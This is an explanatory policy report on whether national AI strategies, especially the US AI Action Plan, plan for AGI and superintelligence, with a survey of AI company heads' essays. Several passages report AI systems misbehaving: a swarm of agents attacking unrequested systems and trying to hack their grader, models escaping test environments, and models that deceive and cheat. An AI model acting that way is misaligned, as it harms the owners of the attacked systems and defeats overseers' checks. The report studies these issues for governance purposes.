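# AGI and superintelligence in national AI strategies since 2023

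## What are AGI and superintelligence, and what would it mean for a state to plan for them?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Neither term has an official definition. Both began among researchers and have since spread to company mission statements, investment forecasts and some government documents. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI* that human-level AGI has become a concrete target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organisations. Most of the team works at one of these organisations, Google DeepMind.

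Governments also write plans for AI. A government that believes the companies' target is achievable has to consider what it would do if somebody reached it, while one that doubts this may reasonably focus on spreading the AI that already exists. Published plans ought to show which of these a government is doing, but readers can tell only if they have settled what "AGI" and "superintelligence" mean and what would count as planning for them.

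### How far the definitions differ

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. He defined it as covering systems that rival the human brain and could replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation, according to the primer *AGI* by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Few people noticed the term, and in 2001 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed it for a book title without knowing of Gubrud's paper, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026).

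Current definitions of AGI disagree on what to measure. OpenAI's charter uses economic work, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses cognitive ability, defining AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores models in ten domains, including reasoning and memory, with tests adapted from psychological tests for people. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory a particular weakness. Both models have since been superseded, but the method still works on newer ones. Genewein and colleagues require only the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks.

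These definitions can classify the same system differently. A system that equals the median adult at everything would be AGI under Genewein and colleagues' definition but fall well short of OpenAI's. Most skilled jobs go to people trained for them, so such a system might still be no use as an accountant. Some definitions are economic. METR cites one that required $100 billion in profits, from a reported agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, and another that required world economic growth of 10%. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in September 2026 that the term no longer has any bearing on the Microsoft agreement, according to the Chinese outlet Huxiu, in *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026). The companies are unlikely to agree on a definition. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) points out that many definitions come from firms whose own products influence how they define the term.

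Experts can therefore look at the same machines and disagree about whether AGI exists. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI arrived with the first large language models, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach, who worked on AGI before the field was popular, holds that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from far less reading, something today's models don't do.

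The choice of definition matters a good deal for a state. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, sets out eight definitions and shows the effects of switching between them. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69-year gap came largely from the difference between the questions, though both dates now look late. RAND also ran exercises in 2024 in which participants imagined the arrival of AGI, and their policy advice varied greatly with the definition they had in mind and the time they thought they had.

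Definitions of superintelligence also differ in how much they require. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) applies the term to systems that match or substantially exceed the highest human performance across important domains, so a system that only equals the best humans would qualify. Genewein and colleagues require far more. Their system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. Both definitions require the system to be general, so a program that beats every human at Go but can do nothing else would not qualify.

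### Frontier AI, automated research and loss of control

Much policy writing avoids both terms and speaks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models (those that can perform a wide variety of tasks) at a given time. A model can belong to the frontier one year and drop out of it the next, and an official who uses the label takes no position on when machines will match people. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, covers only risks at this frontier. This scope is defensible because, as Sarma and colleagues note, systems may become dangerous in cybersecurity, biological research or persuasion before they meet any definition of AGI.

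Automated AI research, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, could shorten the time a government has to react. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the effective computing power behind AI grows about tenfold a year. They multiply yearly growth factors of 1.5 for computing per dollar, 2.5 for spending on hardware and 3 for more efficient algorithms, which gives 11.25. This is exponential growth at a roughly fixed rate. If AI systems themselves speed up the research, each improvement also makes the next one arrive sooner. Taken literally, the mathematics then gives infinite growth in finite time. Real systems run into shortages long before that and growth slows, but nobody knows at what point this would happen here, because the automation of AI research has only just begun. Sarma and colleagues call the degree of automation the leading indicator most relevant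 to sudden gains in capability, and they warn that annual assessments would be too slow if such gains came in the late 2020s.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which advanced AI systems come to operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". By contrast, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not imply that the loss is irreversible, according to Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of the safety organisation Apollo Research. They propose a scale that runs from "deviation", which does some harm but is easy to contain, through "bounded" loss of control, which people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost, to "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and may include human extinction.

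It is still unclear how likely the upper end is. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the scenarios as weakly plausible on present evidence and concludes that governments should keep monitoring the abilities that would make them possible. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* records cases in which models have already crossed the boundaries of their test environments and affected real systems. Such cases would probably count as deviation on the Apollo scale.

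As of December 2026, the question is a practical one. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, scored 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. It also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels of ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Genewein and colleagues list among AI's achievements a proof about the equations of fluid flow and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks. Reliability lags behind. Huxiu reports that Astra could work alone for about twelve hours with a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes with an 80% success rate.

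### What a national AI strategy is

A national AI strategy is a government document that sets aims and tasks for AI across a country. NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, wrote India's, the communications ministry wrote South Africa's, and Russia issued its strategy by decree, according to *AI Policies towards the AGI Challenge*, a survey of official AI documents by Koundouri, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025). In the United States, the White House issued the AI Action Plan in July 2025. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, would not count that as a full national strategy, because they think a plan for keeping ahead in AI technology leaves out most of the harder problem of how the country as a whole should deal with the technology's effects.

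Other government documents have different effects. Laws such as the EU's AI Act can impose penalties on people who break them. A president's executive order instructs government agencies, and a successor can usually withdraw it. A speech shows what a leader wants listeners to believe, but it does not necessarily give officials anything new to do. Classified plans limit every conclusion about state planning because outsiders cannot read them. Even if a government's published strategy omits AGI, its defence ministry may have studied the subject in detail.

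Much of a state's planning for AGI can sit outside its national AI strategy, as one American example shows. In the annual defence law, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), the U.S. Congress ordered the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee must write a policy for systems more advanced than any that exist, including ones that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence", and assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI. Its report is due by 31 January 2027 and may have a classified annex. Congress did not define AGI, though it used the term four times.

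### Three tests for a strategy

A strategy can deal with AGI in three ways. It names AGI if the text mentions it. It aims at AGI if it makes AGI a goal. It plans for AGI if it gives a named body a task, a trigger or a response in case AGI arrives. An invented sentence makes the differences plain:

> The Ministry of Technology will bring safe AI into every hospital by 2030.

This fails all three tests. It is a sentence about diffusion, the spread of existing AI through the economy and public services. Now add an opening clause:

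> As the world moves towards artificial general intelligence, the Ministry of Technology will bring safe AI into every hospital by 2030.

The sentence names AGI, and that is all it does. Strike the clause out again and nobody's work changes. A second addition goes further:

> As the world moves towards artificial general intelligence, the Ministry of Technology will bring safe AI into every hospital by 2030 and fund a national laboratory to build such a system.

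Now the state aims at AGI. It has still given nobody a duty for the day the laboratory succeeds, or for the day a foreign company gets there first. One more sentence supplies that:

> If the AI Safety Institute finds that artificial general intelligence exists anywhere, it will put emergency options before the cabinet within seven days.

The text now passes all three tests, but its trigger is a poor one because the institute could spend a year arguing about whether a system is AGI. Sarma and colleagues recommend observable triggers, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own or doing more than half of AI research. The text would also pass without the laboratory, since a state can plan for AGI without wanting to build it.

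Passing the third test is a matter of degree. The Pentagon's steering committee passes because it is a named body with tasks that concern AGI, but those tasks consist of analysis and policy drafting. Section 1535 does not specify what anyone must do when AGI arrives.

### Why counting words misleads

A strategy can plan for AGI without using the term, so counting mentions of "AGI" can miss relevant plans. Suppose the invented strategy dropped its opening clause and its laboratory, and changed its trigger to "if AI systems do more than half of AI research". A search for "AGI" would find nothing, although the state would be better prepared than before. Real texts can also base duties on what a system does, whatever it is called. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires frontier developers to identify, respond to and report critical safety incidents, and Stix and colleagues note that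 these include loss of control.

Conversely, a strategy may use a grand term for ordinary software. The US executive branch has called all AI "Super Intelligence" since September 2026, and the Chinese term 通用人工智能 can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI such as large language models.

Drafting changes can also alter the count without changing the substance. A bill in the U.S. Senate, *S. 2604* (2025), would have created an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" at the Pentagon by 1 April 2026. The committee that Congress enacted has the same deadline, and its tasks still include AGI, but its name does not. Similarly, the 2025 version of the Singapore definition of loss of control, as Stix and colleagues quote it, referred to "advanced AI systems such as AGI". The 2026 version drops "such as AGI" but describes the same danger.

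Koundouri and colleagues show the problem at a larger scale. They examined official AI documents from eleven countries and the EU and reported that none addressed AGI. This is limited evidence, because their collection mixes laws, strategies and guidelines, and the ten keywords in their published count include "risk", "privacy" and "safe" but not AGI. Word counts are also a poor guide to how strict the rules are. "Risk" makes up 0.885% of the words in both the Australian documents and the EU's AI Act, yet the Australian framework is voluntary and the Act carries penalties. The share is only 0.046% in the Chinese text, although China has mandatory registration and content controls, according to the same survey. Koundouri and colleagues also concede that they had no working definition of AGI, which makes it hard to determine whether current policies deal with it adequately.

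## What do the heads of AI companies say they are building?

Since 2024 the heads of several AI companies have described, in essays and speeches, the systems they want to build. Most give a rough date, a long list of benefits and a shorter list of dangers. Their requests to governments have changed a great deal. In 2024 they mainly wanted more chips and electricity, but by November 2026 the head of one leading company wanted officials to have the power to stop a training run.

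### Early forecasts, 2024 to mid-2025

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, told 36Kr in July 2024 that his company's goal was AGI. He thought it might take two, five or ten years but would come within our lifetimes. He said that DeepSeek's problem was the American ban on exports of advanced chips and had never been money.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *The Intelligence Age* (2024) that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, though he added that it could take longer. Two thousand days from the essay's date, 23 September 2024, end in March 2030, and three thousand end in December 2032. Altman promised shared prosperity and abilities that would have looked like magic to our grandparents. He also warned that without enough chips and energy, countries would fight wars over AI and mostly the rich would use it. He therefore wanted far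 more computing capacity, to make computing cheap.

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes closely with OpenAI. A month after Altman's essay, Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, described what he called "powerful AI" in unusually exact terms. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and could work alone on a task for days or weeks. Millions of copies could run at once, at ten to a hundred times human speed. He thought it could come as early as 2026, or much later. It might then achieve fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology in five to ten years. He wanted democracies to stay ahead by securing their supply of chips and keeping chips from adversaries.

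In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote in a blog post, *Reflections*, that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI as traditionally understood and was starting to aim for superintelligence. Five months later, *The Gentle Singularity* described the transition to superintelligence as already under way. Altman expected systems that produce new insights to arrive in 2026, and perhaps robots that do tasks in the real world in 2027. He wrote that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s.

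Altman's reasoning rests on feedback loops. One is automated AI research, which might do a decade's work in a year. Robots could also eventually build more robots, along with factories and data centres, until the cost of intelligence fell close to the cost of electricity. Altman acknowledged that whole classes of jobs would disappear. He proposed that developers first solve the alignment problem, meaning that they can guarantee that AI systems act towards what people collectively want over the long term. He gave social media feeds as an example of misalignment, because they exploit short-term preferences to keep people scrolling. He said the world should then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, and avoid concentrating it in any person, company or country. He did not call for any particular law.

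### Who names superintelligence as the aim

Other company heads began using the word "superintelligence" within months. In *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote that superintelligence was now in sight and that Meta would give everyone their own to help them pursue their goals. He contrasted this with companies that want to automate all valuable work centrally. He called the rest of the decade the decisive period. He also acknowledged new safety concerns, which he said would make Meta careful about which models it released openly, but he made no request of governments.

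Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, told the company's cloud conference in September 2025 that AGI was now a certainty but only a starting point, and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence that improves itself and surpasses people. That goal was at least as ambitious as Altman's and more ambitious than Liang's. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, and Wu said it would spend more.

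Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, published *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* in November 2025. He rejected a race to AGI and proposed systems that stay within limits and always serve people, with medical diagnosis as a leading example. A superhuman system confined to medicine would be too narrow to count as superintelligence. These limits therefore remove much of what makes the term alarming, but Suleyman's proposal leaves open how Microsoft would keep a more general system within them.

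Amodei has avoided calling his aim "superintelligence". In 2024 he complained of AI leaders who talk about the world after AGI like prophets leading their people to salvation, and he thought a science-fiction tone made people take the claims less seriously. But his aim is much more ambitious than his vocabulary suggests. He describes millions of fast copies of an AI, each better than a Nobel laureate in most fields. These would meet the definition of superintelligence in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, and they come closer to Genewein and colleagues' far stricter definition than the personal assistant Zuckerberg describes. An official who searched company statements for "superintelligence" would find Meta's assistant but could easily miss Anthropic's goal, which Amodei also calls a country of geniuses in a datacenter.

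### From warnings to requests for law

In January 2026, Amodei (2026) warned in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it was unclear whether its institutions were mature enough to use it. He thought AI might be only a year or two from the point where one generation of systems builds the next on its own. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) lists dangers he named, including attacks that could kill millions and AI in the hands of authoritarian governments. He put AI companies in the next tier of risk, because they control large data centres and some of them could influence tens or hundreds of millions of users. He also warned against "doomerism", meaning thinking about these risks in a quasi-religious way, and blamed shrill voices in 2023 and 2024 for a backlash.

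At the time, Anthropic was still asking for fairly light measures, mainly transparency laws and chip export controls. Amodei defended that restraint in June 2026 and then abandoned it. He argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a strict law passed before anyone knew what form the risks would take might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real danger. He changed his mind largely because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability showed that frontier models could disrupt banks and critical infrastructure.

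He now compared AI to aircraft and proposed a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, the American air safety regulator. Qualified outsiders would have to test every model above a threshold of computing power in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. He also suggested wage insurance for workers and tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, then long-term income support if demand for labour fell permanently. He expected powerful AI if existing trends continued for another year or two. He wrote that AI might later resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, but he thought it too early to write rules for that.

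By September, Amodei was concerned about the speed of AI progress, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, chiefly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

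He still promised enormous benefits, including cures for most major diseases within five to ten years. He now wanted a slowdown, although he had seen little sense in the calls for a pause in 2023. He said the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, and compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models do deceive and cheat, and researchers could use an extra year or two to find out why. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on developers spending the time on safety, which is hard for outsiders to check.

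Amodei proposed three steps. The first was to place outside evaluators inside each frontier company with roughly the access of an employee, as some bank regulators do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had asked for international coordination a few days earlier. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalled a night in 2023 when he and a colleague first realized that they would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on the day of Amodei's essay.

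OpenAI's position moved furthest. In 2025 Altman wanted to make superintelligence as cheap and common as possible once it was safe. On 30 November 2026 he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far enough beyond human understanding. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before crossing each new capability threshold. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He has a point, since a limit that "evolves" with progress may never stop anything. The demand to prove safeguards first has more substance, provided someone other than the company judges the proof.

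Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. The same week, Suleyman said there was "no path forward without regulation" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

### Amodei's proposed law and Sacks's objection

Amodei published his most detailed request that day too. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, mainly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because the world would lose the benefits. He proposed legislation built on five principles, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out:

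1. Companies would assess the risks each time they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test frontier models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and other national security risks. The government could block releases, internal use and training, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions.
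3. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement. One way to do this is a waiting period before a much more capable model may help to build its successors.
5. The law would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The waiting period would last 60 to 90 days, according to VandeHei and Allen. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for its own models. It also moved the start of training for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Amodei argued that voluntary steps like these, including the White House Accord the labs signed in September, can never be enough because one company that defects can put the public at risk. To stop China from catching up during a slowdown, he would tighten controls on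 chips, block remote access to data centres and protect model weights (the files that contain a trained model) from theft.

Such a law would give public bodies tasks and powers that apply as AI approaches or passes human level, whether or not the text mentioned AGI. It would therefore go a long way towards meeting the third test of planning for AGI, and much further than the analysis Congress has ordered from the Pentagon.

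David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulation would benefit the companies it is supposed to restrain. According to VandeHei and Allen, he argues that a large lab can spread the fixed costs of assessments and evaluators over one family of models, while a business with many small custom models cannot.

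The strength of Sacks's argument depends on which models Congress decides to cover. Amodei's proposals concern frontier models, and his June version set a computing-power threshold, so a bank that adapts a small model for its own use would most likely not be covered. Sacks would be right if the threshold were low, or if every adapted copy of a frontier model counted as a new one. VandeHei and Allen point out in reply that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that anyone can download and modify. But this supports Sacks's argument more than it weakens it, since a law that covered those models would impose the burdens he describes.

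Sacks could make a better case about newcomers at the frontier, because an industry-wide limit on progress would hold back the companies trying to catch up as well as the leader. Amodei himself wrote in September that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work without "sacrificing commercial advantage". But Amodei has also turned down two things that an established company seeking protection would normally want. According to passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he would leave states free to pass stricter laws in most areas and would not let companies escape liability for harm by showing that they had complied with the rules.

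Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, supports both of these points and criticizes Amodei from the opposite side to Sacks. He says Amodei offers little argument for his claim that careful work can make the risks very small. Amodei believes that a safety-minded company at the front of the field can lead its rivals to raise their own safety standards, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Mowshowitz answers that such a company also pushes its rivals to race towards superintelligence, and that this harm outweighs the benefit if even the best safety practices are inadequate. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field.

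### Do the essays serve to attract money and staff?

All these texts warrant some distrust, because a company head who says that his product may soon outthink humanity is also telling investors that it may be worth an enormous amount. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei called for a slower one, and that it was preparing to sell shares to the public while advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Anthropic filed its prospectus in late October, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) raises the same suspicion about Altman, finding that many of his statements resemble "hustles" or "pitches" and citing *The Gentle Singularity* as an example.

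Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom came because of some responsible practice at the company, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He thinks this is how good practices spread. Their reasons for joining also mean that a reputation for taking danger seriously is a commercial asset for Anthropic, whatever its founders believe.

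Still, the suspicion that this is marketing explains some of the evidence poorly. Amodei was working on AI risk by 2016, years before Anthropic existed. His recent proposals would let officials block his own products, and a company that only wanted to impress investors could have chosen a message that carried less risk to its business. The delay to Anthropic's next model also hurts the company, though only slightly. The best evidence comes from employees. According to reporting that VandeHei and Allen summarise, many at OpenAI and Anthropic believe that their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and some want to stop training new ones. Marketing does not explain why people who see the unreleased systems would hold such views in private.

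Even sincere forecasts can be wrong, and their accuracy matters more to a government than the motives behind them. So far the record is mixed but respectable. Altman predicted that systems capable of new insights would arrive in 2026, and the proof about fluid flow shows that they did. Amodei said in 2024 that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, but that it could also take longer. In June 2026 he still put it a year or two away, which is a modest slip. A ministry would be reading him about right if it treated 2027 or 2028 as a serious possibility without building its whole budget around it.

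## Does America's AI Action Plan deal with AGI?

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published on 23 July 2025, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. Altman had written the month before that the transition to superintelligence was under way, so the White House almost certainly knew about the subject. The plan still recommends several measures that a government worried about AGI would want, including research on controlling AI systems and closer monitoring of foreign projects. Commentators disagree about how far these measures amount to preparation for AGI. Some earlier American documents went further than the plan.

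### Before the plan

President Biden's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, signed on 30 October 2023, does not mention AGI either. Its strictest rules concern "dual-use foundation models", which are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that could seriously threaten security or public health. The order's examples are models that could help non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, find and exploit software flaws automatically, or evade human control through deception.

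Companies that built these models had to tell the Department of Commerce about their training plans, their protection of model weights and the results of their safety tests, including any tests of whether a model could copy or spread itself. By default, the duty applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Owners of computing clusters had to report any that could perform 10²⁰ calculations a second. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ calculations in about twelve days. Officials would therefore have known who owned machines that could train a covered model quickly, as well as who was training one. But the reporting rules gave Commerce no power to stop a model. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, and the Action Plan describes it as the forerunner of "an onerous regulatory regime".

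Biden's order also commissioned a national security memorandum on AI, which he signed on 24 October 2024. The memorandum refers to frontier AI but does not mention AGI. It directed the AI Safety Institute, a testing body inside the Commerce Department, to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The tests would cover hacking and biological and chemical weapons. They would also cover whether a model could carry out malicious acts on its own, or automate the development of other models with dangerous abilities, which is a narrow form of automated AI research.

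The call for AGI came from outside the executive branch. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published an annual report whose first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted the government to sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Secretary of Defense to give AI supplies the highest priority rating, which obliges manufacturers to fill those orders before others.

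The commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second part of this definition describes superintelligence, so the commission was asking for much more than a machine equal to the median adult. Its proposal covered funding and supplies but did not make anyone responsible for keeping the resulting systems under control.

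### What the plan contains

A search of the Action Plan's full text finds no mention of "AGI", "artificial general intelligence", "superintelligence" or "loss of control". "Frontier" appears 15 times, including in the table of contents. Twelve of these refer to frontier AI, and the other three concern scientific discovery, research and energy. The absence of "superintelligence" reflects the Plan's date as well as its subject, since the same administration issued an order in September 2026 that *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) calls a "super intelligence" order.

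The plan has three pillars. Steakin (2025), in *Trump administration's new artificial intelligence plan focuses on deregulation, beating China*, puts the number of federal actions at over 90. The bullet points come to 103, one of which appears twice:

- **Innovation (58 actions).** The White House wants to remove regulations, support models that anyone can download, retrain workers, build scientific datasets and spread AI through the government and armed forces.
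- **Infrastructure (29 actions).** This covers faster permits for data centres, a stronger electricity grid, chip factories, training for electricians and other trades, and cybersecurity.
- **Diplomacy and security (16 actions).** The United States would export its AI to allies, tighten controls on chips and chip-making equipment, counter Chinese influence in international bodies, and test frontier models for national security risks.

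The plan's stated goal is "global dominance" in AI. Its introduction compares the contest with the space race, but the plan sets no end point comparable to the Moon landing. Much of the plan is about spreading the use of AI. The White House sees slow adoption as the current bottleneck, especially in large organisations and in sectors such as healthcare, and wants a "try-first" culture across American industry. A government that expected AGI within a few years might still want wider adoption, but it would probably not treat slow adoption as the main obstacle.

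All 103 items in the plan are recommendations. Many name a lead agency, but none has a budget or a deadline. Biden's executive order set deadlines of 90, 180 or 270 days for much of its work.

### Provisions that would matter if AGI came

About a fifth of the actions would be useful to a government facing AGI, and the most surprising of these concern research. The White House concedes that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It wants DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to lead a programme researching how to explain models' outputs (interpretability), keep systems within limits even if they misbehave (control), and make them harder to fool with hostile inputs.

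The plan's reason for this work is that military commanders cannot safely rely on a system whose behaviour they cannot predict. The work could also help with AGI, because a method that exposes deception in a military model might expose it in a far more capable one. But researchers trying to make present systems dependable have no particular reason to check whether their methods still work on systems cleverer than the people supervising them.

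The plan's second useful part is government testing. It puts the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute, in charge of evaluating frontier models in partnership with their developers. The plan gives a sensible reason for starting with American models: the United States leads, so dangers in its models are likely to preview what adversaries will soon have.

The plan's list of dangers is shorter than Biden's, however. It covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and new security vulnerabilities, but leaves out evasion of human control, self-copying and automated AI development, which were on Biden's list. The nearest substitute is a promise in the introduction to monitor for "emerging and unforeseen risks". In June 2026, days after Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity, the Republican senator Jim Banks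 was still asking the administration to make voluntary federal testing account for AI that improves itself without human intervention, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026).

The Action Plan is stricter on biosecurity than Biden's executive order. Laboratories buy synthetic DNA from specialised companies, and a terrorist with an AI system's help could try to do the same. Biden's order would have let research institutions satisfy their funders with an attestation that their supplier screened its orders. The Action Plan calls for enforcement instead of voluntary attestation, and for a way for suppliers to share data about suspicious customers. These checks would work whether a person or an AI system had designed the dangerous sequence.

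The plan also asks the intelligence agencies, the Department of Energy, CAISI and the White House to collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. This provision is the most likely to give warning of a foreign AGI project, though it appears in a chapter on AI adoption. The Pentagon would also arrange priority access to commercial computing for a national emergency, and a new research hub at the Department of Labor would prepare scenarios for "a range of potential AI impact levels". The hub could study mass replacement of workers, although the plan's introduction promises that AI will complement Americans' work and not replace it.

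One recommendation could leave the country less prepared. The White House wants agencies to consider a state's AI rules when they award AI-related money, and to limit funds if those rules are burdensome. It also promises not to interfere with "prudent" laws, but it doesn't define "burdensome" or "prudent". California's Senate Bill 53, which includes a duty to report loss of control, became law two months later. If federal officials judged that law burdensome, California could lose money for having a safeguard that the federal plan lacks.

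### Critics and a defender

Some of the first criticism came from people who liked the plan. In *Trump's New AI Plan Is Necessary but Insufficient*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Pethokoukis (2025) agreed that comprehensive regulation was the wrong approach and welcomed the emphasis on building. But he found the plan "conspicuously silent" on AGI and superintelligence, and worried that it left the country exposed to machines that might one day outthink their makers and act against their wishes. He cited proposals that a fuller strategy might include: new doctrines of deterrence between states, tighter controls on computing, oversight of data centres, rigorous alignment testing and, from RAND, monitoring of frontier models. He wanted to know what the Trump administration's own version would be.

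Insurance Journal's *‘AI Action Plan’ Does Not Address AGI, Superintelligence, or Alternate Intelligence* (2025) objected to the research chapter in particular. It called the interpretability work commendable but far too little, because more capable systems will be harder to understand. Its example was AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go only by playing against itself. The program soon beat systems that had studied human games, using moves that people had rarely or never considered. The comparison understates the problem, because anyone can see who won a game of Go, while the results of a strange economic or military decision may take years to appear. The article also argued that the government has to pay for interpretability research because companies earn less from it than from building stronger systems. The Action Plan proposes such research but specifies no funding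 amount.

Mowshowitz (2025) gives the best-known defence of the plan in *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*. He disliked its talk of racing and dominance, and noted that it omits existential risk and loss of control as well as AGI, but he judged its proposals far better than its rhetoric. He believes its drafters were trying to prepare the country for AGI as well as they could without saying so. He points out that the plan pleased people who disagree about almost everything else in AI: Anthropic praised it, and so did xAI, which welcomed the removal of regulatory barriers. He argues that this is because safety and speed do not yet conflict much, since nobody can deploy a system they cannot rely on.

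Much of his argument is persuasive, since a White House that wanted only speed had no need to write about biosecurity or admit that experts do not understand frontier models. His claim about hidden intentions is the weakest part. Testing for weapons risks, screening DNA orders and spying on foreign laboratories all make sense to officials who have never thought about AGI, so these provisions cannot show what the White House had in mind.

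Mowshowitz also makes some of the best arguments against the plan. He asks how CAISI will get to test models before their release, and what the government will do if it finds something. The plan answers neither question. He finds the incident-response provisions too small even for the practical problems they address, and remarks that more frameworks and roadmaps may look inadequate to anyone who expects AGI in 2028. He also concedes that safety and rapid progress will conflict at some point. Officials would face that conflict if a test showed that a model was both very valuable and very dangerous, and the plan offers no guidance for that case. His defence is therefore compatible with Pethokoukis's criticism, because the provisions are useful but do not address the hardest decisions.

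### The Genesis Mission

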